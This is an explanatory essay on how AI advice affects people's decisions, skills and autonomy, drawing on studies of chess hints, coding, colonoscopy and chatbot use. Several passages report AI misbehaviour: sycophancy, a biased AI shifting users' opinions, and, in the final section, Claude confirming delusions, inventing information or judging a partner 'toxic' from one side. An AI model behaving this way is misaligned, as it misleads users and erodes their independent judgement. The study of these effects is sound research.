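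Glessmer notes that both groups also improved more than club members who didn't use the platform, so even frequent help was better than no training app, at least for people who kept playing. Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests. The experiment didn't test either idea, but Dana can easily impose a similar limit on herself by drafting the reply before she opens the chat.

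### A warning or an answer

The automatic alerts in the chess app marked important positions without recommending a move. In a separate experiment, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such alerts, which they call attention signals, with action signals, which recommend a particular move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games with attention signals, action signals or no help.

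When the AI told players what to play at critical moments (an action signal), they chose better moves, but they took longer and made more mistakes on the following moves, which they played without help. Attention signals, which told players that a good move existed without naming it, improved the critical moves less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if they can't find it.

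One reason for the trouble after an action signal may be that an excellent move can lead to a position the player doesn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best action for a strong AI assumes excellent follow-up, which a person may not manage. An adviser should therefore look for the action that maximises

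immediate result + expected later results, given how this person will actually continue

Suppose the AI can suggest two openings for Dana's salary negotiation. An aggressive one would gain her $8,000 if she handled the rest of the conversation perfectly, but only $2,000 if she handled it as she probably would. A plain request would gain her $5,000 if she handled the rest perfectly and $4,000 if she handled it as she probably would. The aggressive opening is better if the AI will guide her through the whole conversation, but the plain request is better if she will be alone on the phone, so she should tell the AI which to expect.

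Dana can also ask for an attention signal instead of a verdict. For example, she can ask "Which clauses of this contract should I read most carefully?" rather than "Should I sign it?" The first question suits someone who can understand the clauses but doesn't have time to study forty pages. If she can't understand them, the answer will only direct her to clauses she can't follow.

### Verdicts, options and arguments

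Some evidence supports giving people considerations instead of a verdict. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answers made them better at spotting flawed claims. But holding back part of an answer doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when given a partial solution than when given no explanation, and least likely when given a complete solution. Complete solutions may be easier to check because readers don't have to fill in missing steps.

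A list of arguments can also hide the AI's estimate of how strong they are. Suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance that Dana would be glad she took the job. If she asks for the arguments on both sides, it may give her four for each, and the decision will look evenly balanced. She would have to weigh them herself, and the experiments on advice suggest that people often do this badly. If the AI is accurate, its weighing of the arguments may be the most valuable part of its answer.

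Dana could get both by asking in stages. She would first ask what options and facts she has overlooked, then update her written view, and only then ask what the AI would recommend and how confident it is. If the recommendation surprised her, she could ask which consideration made the difference. This is too much work for a question about her notice period, where she just wants the answer and the clause that proves it.

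An immediate verdict also makes sense in an emergency. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who gets a warning to change course to avoid a collision and has no time to weigh alternatives. Few of the decisions people take to a chatbot are this urgent, but many people still ask for an immediate verdict.

Asking for options is most useful early, when Dana may have framed the question too narrowly. She has been choosing between taking the job and refusing it, but she could also ask the new firm for two days a week of remote work, or use the offer to negotiate with her current employer. If she asked the AI only whether to take the job, its answer might be accurate and still leave out both possibilities.

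### What the adviser should do

Dana shouldn't have to think of all this herself. AI companies can train their models to ask about missing facts and point out neglected options. Some companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, often called model specs or constitutions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes text on giving advice that such a document could include in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026).

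Under the draft, the AI is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It asks clarifying questions if it lacks context, but gives a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough. If a user presents a decision as a choice between two options, it points out alternatives. If the stakes are unusually high, it asks whether the user should be deciding so quickly, alone or on so little information. When it disagrees, it says so openly and briefly, then helps with what the user has chosen, unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

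In one of Forethought's examples, a product manager at a bank feels "the itch" to do something else and asks for options. The ideal reply lists several, including starting a company, and then asks why the manager feels the itch. When the manager answers that the work feels monotonous and they want something more meaningful, the AI warns that many founders find their work monotonous too.

The author spent a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions "very tentative". Its evidence is four invented scenarios and the author's own judgement of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered them. The author thinks the models analysed the question in detail when they should have asked for more context or questioned how the user was making the decision. Newer models may behave differently. The draft also lacks an instruction for the AI to find out whether the user wants to get better at this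 kind of decision or just wants the answer, a gap the chess experiment makes obvious.

An adviser that follows these rules could be annoying, as the author admits. Clarifying questions, at least, don't seem to annoy people much. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant to plan things like a trip, a car purchase or a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Only 17% of this group agreed that answering took extra effort, and they were more satisfied with the assistant than the people it hadn't questioned.

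The questions had a different drawback, which the users probably didn't notice. They seem to have made people more likely to accept plans in general, without making them much better or worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Each person saw one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of the correct plans unchanged, compared with 61% for the others, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. Being more accepting is harmless if nearly all the plans are good.

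People were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with such a mistake, compared with 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere. If an AI asks Dana whether she would prefer a house or a flat near the new job, then suggests a lovely house above her budget, she may overlook the price. After answering an AI's questions, she should check its plan against all her original requirements, including the ones it seems to have understood.

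Challenging how someone makes a decision is more intrusive than asking what they prefer, and the study by Zheng and colleagues doesn't show how people would react to that. But it isn't necessarily paternalistic. If Dana asks which job to take and the AI asks whether she has talked to her parents, it hasn't taken any choice away from her. Refusing to answer until she had talked to them would be paternalistic, and the draft doesn't allow this. A friend who never raised such questions for fear of seeming rude would be less useful.

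The charge is more convincing when the AI raises considerations that serve other people. Under the draft, the AI would mention work with social impact to someone who asked only about career options, because it may have a view about what is good for society. The worry here is more that the adviser has an agenda than that it is paternalistic. The draft's answer is that the AI should say openly that it is raising a separate point and shouldn't push it. That seems reasonable for one sentence in a long reply, but less so if the AI raises the same point every time someone mentions their job.

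To limit the annoyance, the draft tells the AI to hold back if it expects the user to find a comment preachy or a challenge frustrating. This is risky, because the people who most need their decisions questioned often want it least. An AI that predicts irritation well could follow the instruction and still be as sycophantic as before. The draft partly deals with this by asking whether the user would be grateful "either now or in hindsight", but users can show irritation immediately and may not feel grateful until years later, if at all.

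User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an adviser challenges people too much. In the meal experiment, the people who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong.

People could instead choose the amount of interference themselves. When the chess researchers asked players who had the button what they would want in future training, the largest group, 40%, chose no tips. Letting players switch the button off themselves avoids the paternalism of a company removing it for everyone's own good. Dana could tell her assistant to ask what she would do before it answers any question about her clients, and to question her reasoning freely on anything hard to undo. When she has ten minutes left and just wants the notice period, she can tell it to skip those questions.

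## What regular advice does to skill

Suppose Dana's AI assistant has drafted all her replies to client complaints for two years. One day a client phones to complain while she is away from her desk, and she handles the call badly. If she was new to complaints when she got the assistant, she may never have learned how to settle one. If she was already good at it, her skill may have faded. Or she may still have the skill but put the client off until she can ask the assistant, because working things out alone now feels like too much trouble.

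Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance that results from relying on assistance. The term covers people whose skills have faded and people who have stopped trying, but not people who never learned the skill. A beginner needs a lot of practice and a rusty expert perhaps only a little, while someone who has stopped trying may just need a reason to try.

Most experiments can't separate these effects. They typically give one group an AI for a session, let another group practise alone, and then test everyone without the AI. If the AI group does worse, it may just have practised less. Trattner recommends adding a group that gets no practice, which can show whether using the AI was worse than doing something unrelated. To show that people lost a skill, researchers also have to test them before they get the AI.

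### Skills that never form

Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students who had no AI, but did worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, give the loss as 0.19 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student down to the 42nd percentile. A version of the AI that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely removed the harm.

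Working programmers showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar software library. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a later quiz without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

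The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of these, which included delegating the whole task and repeatedly asking the AI to fix errors, average quiz scores were between 24% and 39%. In the other three, they were between 65% and 86%. The best scores came from developers who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. But only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern includes only a few people. They also chose how to use it, so the patterns may not have caused the differences in scores.

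People can also finish work without understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they extended the game without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

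With the agent, novices also produced code as accurate as the experts'. A manager who saw only the finished games couldn't have told who understood programming. Dana's firm may face the same problem if it hires a trainee who answers complaints with an AI.

How much people think before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 people solving puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could pay a small part of their earnings to reveal an object's position, and then alone again. Nearly everyone improved. Each extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with an estimated 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests did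 not predict either after adjusting for initial ability.

The link with independent work was only just distinguishable from chance, and people who like puzzles may both work alone for longer and learn faster. The randomised part of the experiment gave a more modest result. People with cheap, expensive or no help were equally accurate at the end, but those who had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had none.

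### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The researchers also collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and the average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, so the loss in the Turkish classes isn't typical.

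Contractor and Reyes point out that the losses often come from experiments where the AI could do the learner's practice, and the gains from experiments where it acted as a coach. Their own students fit this pattern. Those who mostly had the AI write for them produced better essays while they could use it, but the improvement disappeared a week later. Those who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains on the test.

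The effect probably also depends on what people are trying to learn. A clear explanation can teach someone a fact about gene editing, but people get better at fractions or debugging largely by practicing. Settling complaints is more like debugging, so the gains on tests of knowledge are little reassurance for Dana.

One of the positive results also conflicts with the advice to think first and ask later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study an economics text for 25 minutes before a test. Students with an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor did not clearly benefit from it. The difference between the two tutor groups could be chance, but it doesn't support making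 people wait. Waiting may be more useful when the AI could otherwise complete the task, which it couldn't do here because the students' only task was to learn.

The form of the advice can also affect how much people learn from it. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises. People did better alone after contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with the one a person would be likely to make, than after ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. Trattner also describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better on a decision task while they had an AI, then showed neither a loss nor a gain without it.

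Few of these studies lasted long. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions. Trattner's survey includes an exception, in which Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students to estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered scores on closed-book exams. Students weren't randomly assigned to adopt AI, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have progressed without it.

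### Losing the willingness to try

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure willingness separately from skill. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first two, some people worked through fraction problems with access to GPT-5 and others worked without AI. Everyone was then given three more problems to do alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer cost them money.

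The table shows what happened on the final problems. The last column leaves out the skipped problems and follows from the other two.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI / controls | Skipped, after AI / controls | Solved if attempted, after AI / controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Second, fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Third, reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

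The first experiment almost certainly exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could reach that threshold by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the controls, so the remaining controls were probably already better at fractions. The second experiment selected people by a test they took before anyone had access to the AI, so its six-point gap is the better estimate.

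Skipping explains only part of the gaps, since people who had used AI also solved fewer of the problems they attempted. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the most likely reasons are that they had practised less or were making less effort. The evidence that people became less willing to try is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the better-controlled fractions experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. These participants also lost nothing by skipping, whereas Dana would have a client waiting on the phone.

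Liu and colleagues suggest that people who are used to instant answers start to find unaided work slow. People who rarely work without AI may also fail to discover what they can do on their own. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. The experiments also can't show whether the effect lasts, because participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI.

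In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the controls. But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. People who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. Not using the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated than the controls, although the groups had scored similarly on three easy problems at the start. Differences in ability or motivation may also explain some of the low score among people who asked for answers.

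A more accurate AI wouldn't prevent these losses. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the solutions in advance, and the help in the puzzle experiment was always right. People missed out on practice because the help was good enough to replace it.

### Skills that fade

The best-known study of whether experts lose skill after working with AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results, which Budzyń and colleagues published. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three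 months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou worries that the two groups may have differed in other ways too, and notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how many adenomas they found. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance.

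Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising medicine for 28 years on average and were still doing examinations without AI, so three months seems too short for them to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to the AI's marks and searched the screen less actively when the marks were missing. That would still be bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse.

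*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

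Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors while they were still using the AI on other patients, whereas their own trial tested doctors after the AI was gone. Any loss may therefore have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. A real decline is still possible, because the trial's margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%.

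Two other colonoscopy studies are fairly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI held steady, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

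*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost skill. The Norwegian trial, which the review doesn't include, weakens the case further. Studies so far have found nothing like the wasted brains in *The Whispering Earring*, though few have looked for losses over years of heavy use.

Experts can even improve. Shin and colleagues compared professional Go players' moves over seven decades and found that the players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They could study with the programs but had to play their games alone. Dana could do the same by settling a complaint herself and then asking the AI what she should have done differently.

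### A toy model of upkeep

A toy model shows how much practice might be enough to keep a skill, but its numbers are invented.

Let Dana's skill at settling complaints be s, which runs from 0 to 1, and suppose she gets one complaint a week. She handles a share u of them alone. Each one she handles alone closes a fraction g of the gap between her skill and 1, and each week she loses a fraction d of whatever skill she has. Her average weekly change is

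g·u·(1 − s) − d·s

Her skill settles where the learning and the fading cancel out, so that this change is zero:

s = gu / (gu + d)

With g = 0.2 and d = 0.02, the model gives these results:

| Share handled alone (u) | Skill settles at | Weeks to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 34 |

Dana could hand three-quarters of her complaints to the assistant and still keep nearly four-fifths of her skill. If she then went from handling one complaint in four herself to one in ten, she would lose slightly more skill than she lost in the first cut. So a little regular practice preserves much of her skill, but the less she practises, the more she loses by cutting back further.

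Skill fades more slowly than it recovers. If Dana goes from handling every complaint alone to handling one in ten, she takes 17 weeks to lose half of the skill she will eventually lose. If she then goes back to handling them all, she regains half of what she lost in about three weeks. A 15-minute experiment could not detect such a gradual loss. A trial that tests people for months after removing the AI might also miss it, because they would recover during the test.

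In the model, Dana learns nothing from a complaint she handles with help, which is too pessimistic. Suppose she learns 30% as much from an assisted complaint as from one she handles alone. Handling one in ten alone would then keep her skill at 0.79 instead of 0.5. Drafting her own reply before she looks at the AI's, or asking why its reply is better, might raise that 30% considerably.

Skill also depends on how often a decision comes up. If Dana got a complaint only once every 50 weeks, her skill would settle at 0.17 even if she handled every one alone, because she would forget most of what she learned before the next. Job offers are about that rare, so preserving her skill is a poor reason to decide about this one alone.

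### Skills for when the adviser is absent

Dana can't keep up every skill, and she wouldn't want to. The clearest candidates for practice are the skills she will need when she can't ask the assistant. How much practice they deserve depends on how often that happens, how bad a mistake would be, and whether she could wait until the assistant is available again, as she usually can with a tax return but not with a client on the phone.

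Aviation is the best precedent. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight, but if one disconnects, the pilots have to take over at once. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. US rules also require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots who fall short can catch up in an approved simulator. These measures are meant to give pilots a minimum amount of practice while letting them use the autopilot the rest of the time.

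But practice preserves only the skills that people practise. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues in which the flying skills that faded were mostly mental ones, such as navigating and remembering procedures. Three landings won't do much to preserve those. Similarly, Dana might write the occasional reply herself and still lose the harder skill of working out what an angry client actually wants.

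Practising without AI can also harm other people. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If those figures apply to a clinic, its doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 examinations they did alone to stay in practice. It would be better for doctors to search first and see the AI's marks before the examination ends, or to practise on recordings. The Norwegian results suggest that the harm may be much smaller when the doctors are experienced.

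### Skills for checking the adviser

Some skills matter because they help a person notice when the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, the AI was right 95% of the time, and a mistake would cost Dana $2,000. She used her own reading of the contract to decide when to pay a lawyer $150 to prevent one. The next table shows what happens to this safeguard if she becomes less accurate but her errors stay independent of the AI's.

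| Dana's accuracy alone | Disagreements per 100 questions | Chance the AI is wrong when they disagree | Expected loss without the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23 | 17% | $350 |
| 65% | 37 | 9% | $180 |
| 50% | 50 | 5% | $100 |

If Dana's own accuracy fell to 65%, the lawyer would barely be worth paying, and Dana would call more often while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. At 50%, she would learn nothing from disagreeing with the AI and might as well not read the contract. She would still give the right answer 95% of the time by following the AI, so she might never notice that she could no longer catch its mistakes.

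Checking work doesn't require every skill that doing it requires. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who supervise AI-written code need to read it, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it, but that remembering exact syntax matters less. Dana may not need to remember how to draft a notice clause as long as she can still understand one.

Unfortunately, reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas are the same skills that the developers in that experiment learned less well with AI. The students who used the coding agent had the same trouble with their own games. Neither experiment tested whether people could learn to check work by practising only checking. If they can't, they may have to keep doing some of the work to supervise the rest.

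Checking also becomes less valuable as AI improves. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, Dana's expected loss when she disagrees with it falls from $350 to about $80, so the lawyer is no longer worth paying. Her skill at reading contracts would mostly produce false alarms on ordinary ones, though it could still be worth maintaining for decisions with much higher stakes.

### Skills worth having anyway, and skills to let go

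People also value some skills for their own sake. They still play chess and Go, although programs have long played both far better than any human. Someone who loves writing letters loses something if an AI writes them all, even if the letters improve and the AI is always available. Experiments on performance can't settle how much that loss matters, and it needn't matter equally to everyone.

It makes sense to let many other skills decline. Few adults regret being slow at long division. If Dana spends an hour a week practising a skill that she will never need alone, never use to check anything and doesn't enjoy, she loses the hour and probably makes worse decisions during it. A fall in unaided performance that only an experiment would reveal is hard to count as a harm, though critics of AI often treat any fall as one.

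The case is weaker for children, because they need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who can't do fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do the fractions. The same may be true of Dana's trainee, who could need to spend a year answering simple complaints to get good at difficult ones. An experienced colleague who stops answering the simple ones loses much less.

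Employers may not leave room for this practice. De Jong notes that a firm that measures workers by speed has little reason to slow them down, and that competing tools may offer the same help without the delay. Software can prompt people to think for themselves, but de Jong warns that they may learn to click through the prompts or come to reflect only when prompted.

Dana also can't judge her skill from the work she does with the assistant. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people later did worse without help than their performance with it had suggested. To check whether she can still settle a complaint herself, she could answer one each month before seeing the assistant's draft, then ask a colleague to compare her answer with the draft.

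## Personal decisions that have no agreed right answer

Dana's decision about the job depends partly on what she cares about, and she may not have worked that out yet. So nobody can judge her decision the way a colleague can judge which of two replies to a client is better.

Suppose an AI estimates that a woman considering a new job would be $15,000 a year better off after tax and rent, but would see her parents once a month instead of once a week, which is 40 fewer visits a year. On these figures, she should take the job only if a visit is worth less than $375 to her. A more accurate AI could improve both estimates, but even one that got all the facts right couldn't look up what a visit is worth to her, because she has never had to put a price on one and may have no settled view.

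She may form that view only by choosing. If she moves, she will make friends and get absorbed in the work, and a year later a visit might be worth $200 to her. If she stays and helps to look after her father, she might come to value a visit at $600. Either way, she would be glad of her choice. An AI could be right to predict a 90% chance that she would be glad if she took the job and a 90% chance that she would be glad if she stayed. People deciding whether to leave a partner or change career often face the same difficulty.

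Accurate advice can still rule options out. If the new firm is likely to close within a year, Dana should probably refuse the offer, whatever a visit is worth to her. Many choices that feel like conflicts between values may depend mostly on such facts, and people who call a decision "personal" can be too quick to dismiss a good forecast. But when the facts rule out neither option, the AI's record of accuracy gives people little reason to follow its choice. Researchers have to ask instead how advice affects a person's ability to decide.

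### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers call this ability autonomy. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe two conditions for it that most accounts share. Competence means having the capacities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Authenticity means that the values behind a decision are really the person's own. Advice can serve or damage either one, as these examples from Dana's case show:

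| Condition | Advice that serves it | Advice that damages it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The AI helps her to imagine an ordinary week in each town, including the evenings alone | She asks about so many choices that she stops trusting her own judgement |
| Authenticity | The AI points out that she has mentioned her father in every message and the salary only once | The AI keeps describing the job as the ambitious choice, and she starts to put ambition first without noticing |

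For Buijsman and colleagues, competence includes the ability to notice when one's own thinking is going wrong. Most tools make this easier because their failures are visible. A user can see that a shovel is bent, but a chatbot's bad answers read much like its good ones, so nothing prompts the user to stop and think.

As a minimal test of authenticity, they propose that a person must be able to become aware that their values have shifted, because otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits who they are. Their best evidence that people miss such shifts is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a biased AI. The writers' posts leaned towards the AI's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% when it contradicted that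 opinion. However, a view about social media is very different from a view about one's parents, and the experiment measured opinions straight after the writing.

The test also seems too strict if it requires people to notice every influence. Friends, parents and novels change people's values all the time without their noticing, and few would call all those changes inauthentic. A weaker version is more useful. Dana can write down what matters to her before she starts asking, then reread it after a month of conversations. If her family has dropped from first place to third, she can ask herself why. She may have learned something, or she may only have been swayed by hearing a word like "ambitious" over and over.

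Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people's values changing than about people losing skills, since a person can often rebuild a skill by practising without the AI. But someone whose values have changed would have to use the new values to judge whether the change was a mistake.

### Asking for a verdict on one's own life

The closest look at how people bring such questions to chatbots comes from Cheng and colleagues, who sorted requests into eight roles. In four of them the user seeks a verdict, which the researchers call using the AI as an oracle. In the other four the user seeks help in thinking. The examples here are Dana's:

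| What the user wants to do | Role that gives a verdict | Role that helps the user think |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Is my mother angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain my mother's silence?" |
| Judge right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to move?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see the move?" |
| Choose an action | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
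| Express themselves | Ghost-writer: "Write a message telling my parents." | Editor: "Make my message to my parents warmer." |

The researchers recruited 52 people in the US who donated an analysis of their ChatGPT or Claude histories. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, which an AI model sorted into the eight roles or set aside as irrelevant. For a given person, the odds of asking for a verdict in a personal question rose by about 40% a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions one year, for example, would do so in about 58% the next. Requests to interpret a situation grew fastest, and requests for a range of options became less common.

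Requests for verdicts stayed at roughly the same share of everything people typed, partly because people asked for far fewer ghost-written personal messages. Excluding those writing requests, the share rose on this measure too. People also sent about twice as many messages each year as the year before, so the number of verdicts they asked for more than doubled annually. However, Cheng and colleagues found no overall change in the share in a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

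Some of the requests they count as verdict-seeking may just reflect how people usually phrase questions in English. They count "Why do I keep procrastinating?" as verdict-seeking but not "List common reasons for procrastination", yet the same person could type either and want the same answer. This may help explain why, in the public collections, over 90% of requests about understanding people or judging behaviour were counted as verdict-seeking, compared with under half of requests about choosing an action.

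Before seeing their results, participants said which roles they used most. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, and participants tended to underestimate how often they used verdict-giving roles. When a verdict-giving role was among a person's three most common, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles that help people think.

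After seeing this, nearly half of the participants (23) said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 said they used it about the right amount. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI for verdicts. Only six leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do on personal questions, and the largest group wanted an equal mix of direction and help. The wording may have encouraged some of this discomfort, because the researchers described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves as doing the second.

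The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they already used AI regularly for personal matters, and 52 of those finished. More fundamentally, the researchers measured only people's requests, not what resulted from them. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" may disagree entirely with the answer and feel surer of their own view.

People seem to ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask a person. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with a partner described as either an AI or another participant. They asked for a verdict in 20% of messages to the supposed AI and 11% of messages to the supposed human. Both partners were really AIs, but the one playing a human had different instructions, so its replies may account for some of the gap.

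Developers could train models to give fewer verdicts, as Cheng and colleagues did with some small models. When people were shown pairs of replies, they chose the one without a verdict 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help the reader develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which differs from an even split by an amount that could be chance. A company that held back verdicts would therefore lose a little approval, and its users might not think they had gained anything.

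### Conversations that could go wrong

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often such requests turn into something worrying by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment.

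One AI model first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as most coding help. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe on each of the three counts. Anthropic gives the severe rates in a summary of the research:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes information up | 1 in 1,300 |
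| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software. In a typical relationship case, the user repeatedly asked whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing one side. In another common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages to a romantic interest and the user apparently sent them unchanged.

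None of these rates measures how many people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has the same kind of potential influence over a patient, and that what matters is whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. The severe category for values would include someone who left every moral question to Claude, even if Claude's verdicts always matched their own values perfectly, in which case they would not be disempowered under the researchers' own definition.

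The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, and typically said so. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are too low, since people who regret following advice seldom go back to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough, because although over 95% came within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels, and "mild" counts as a match for "moderate".

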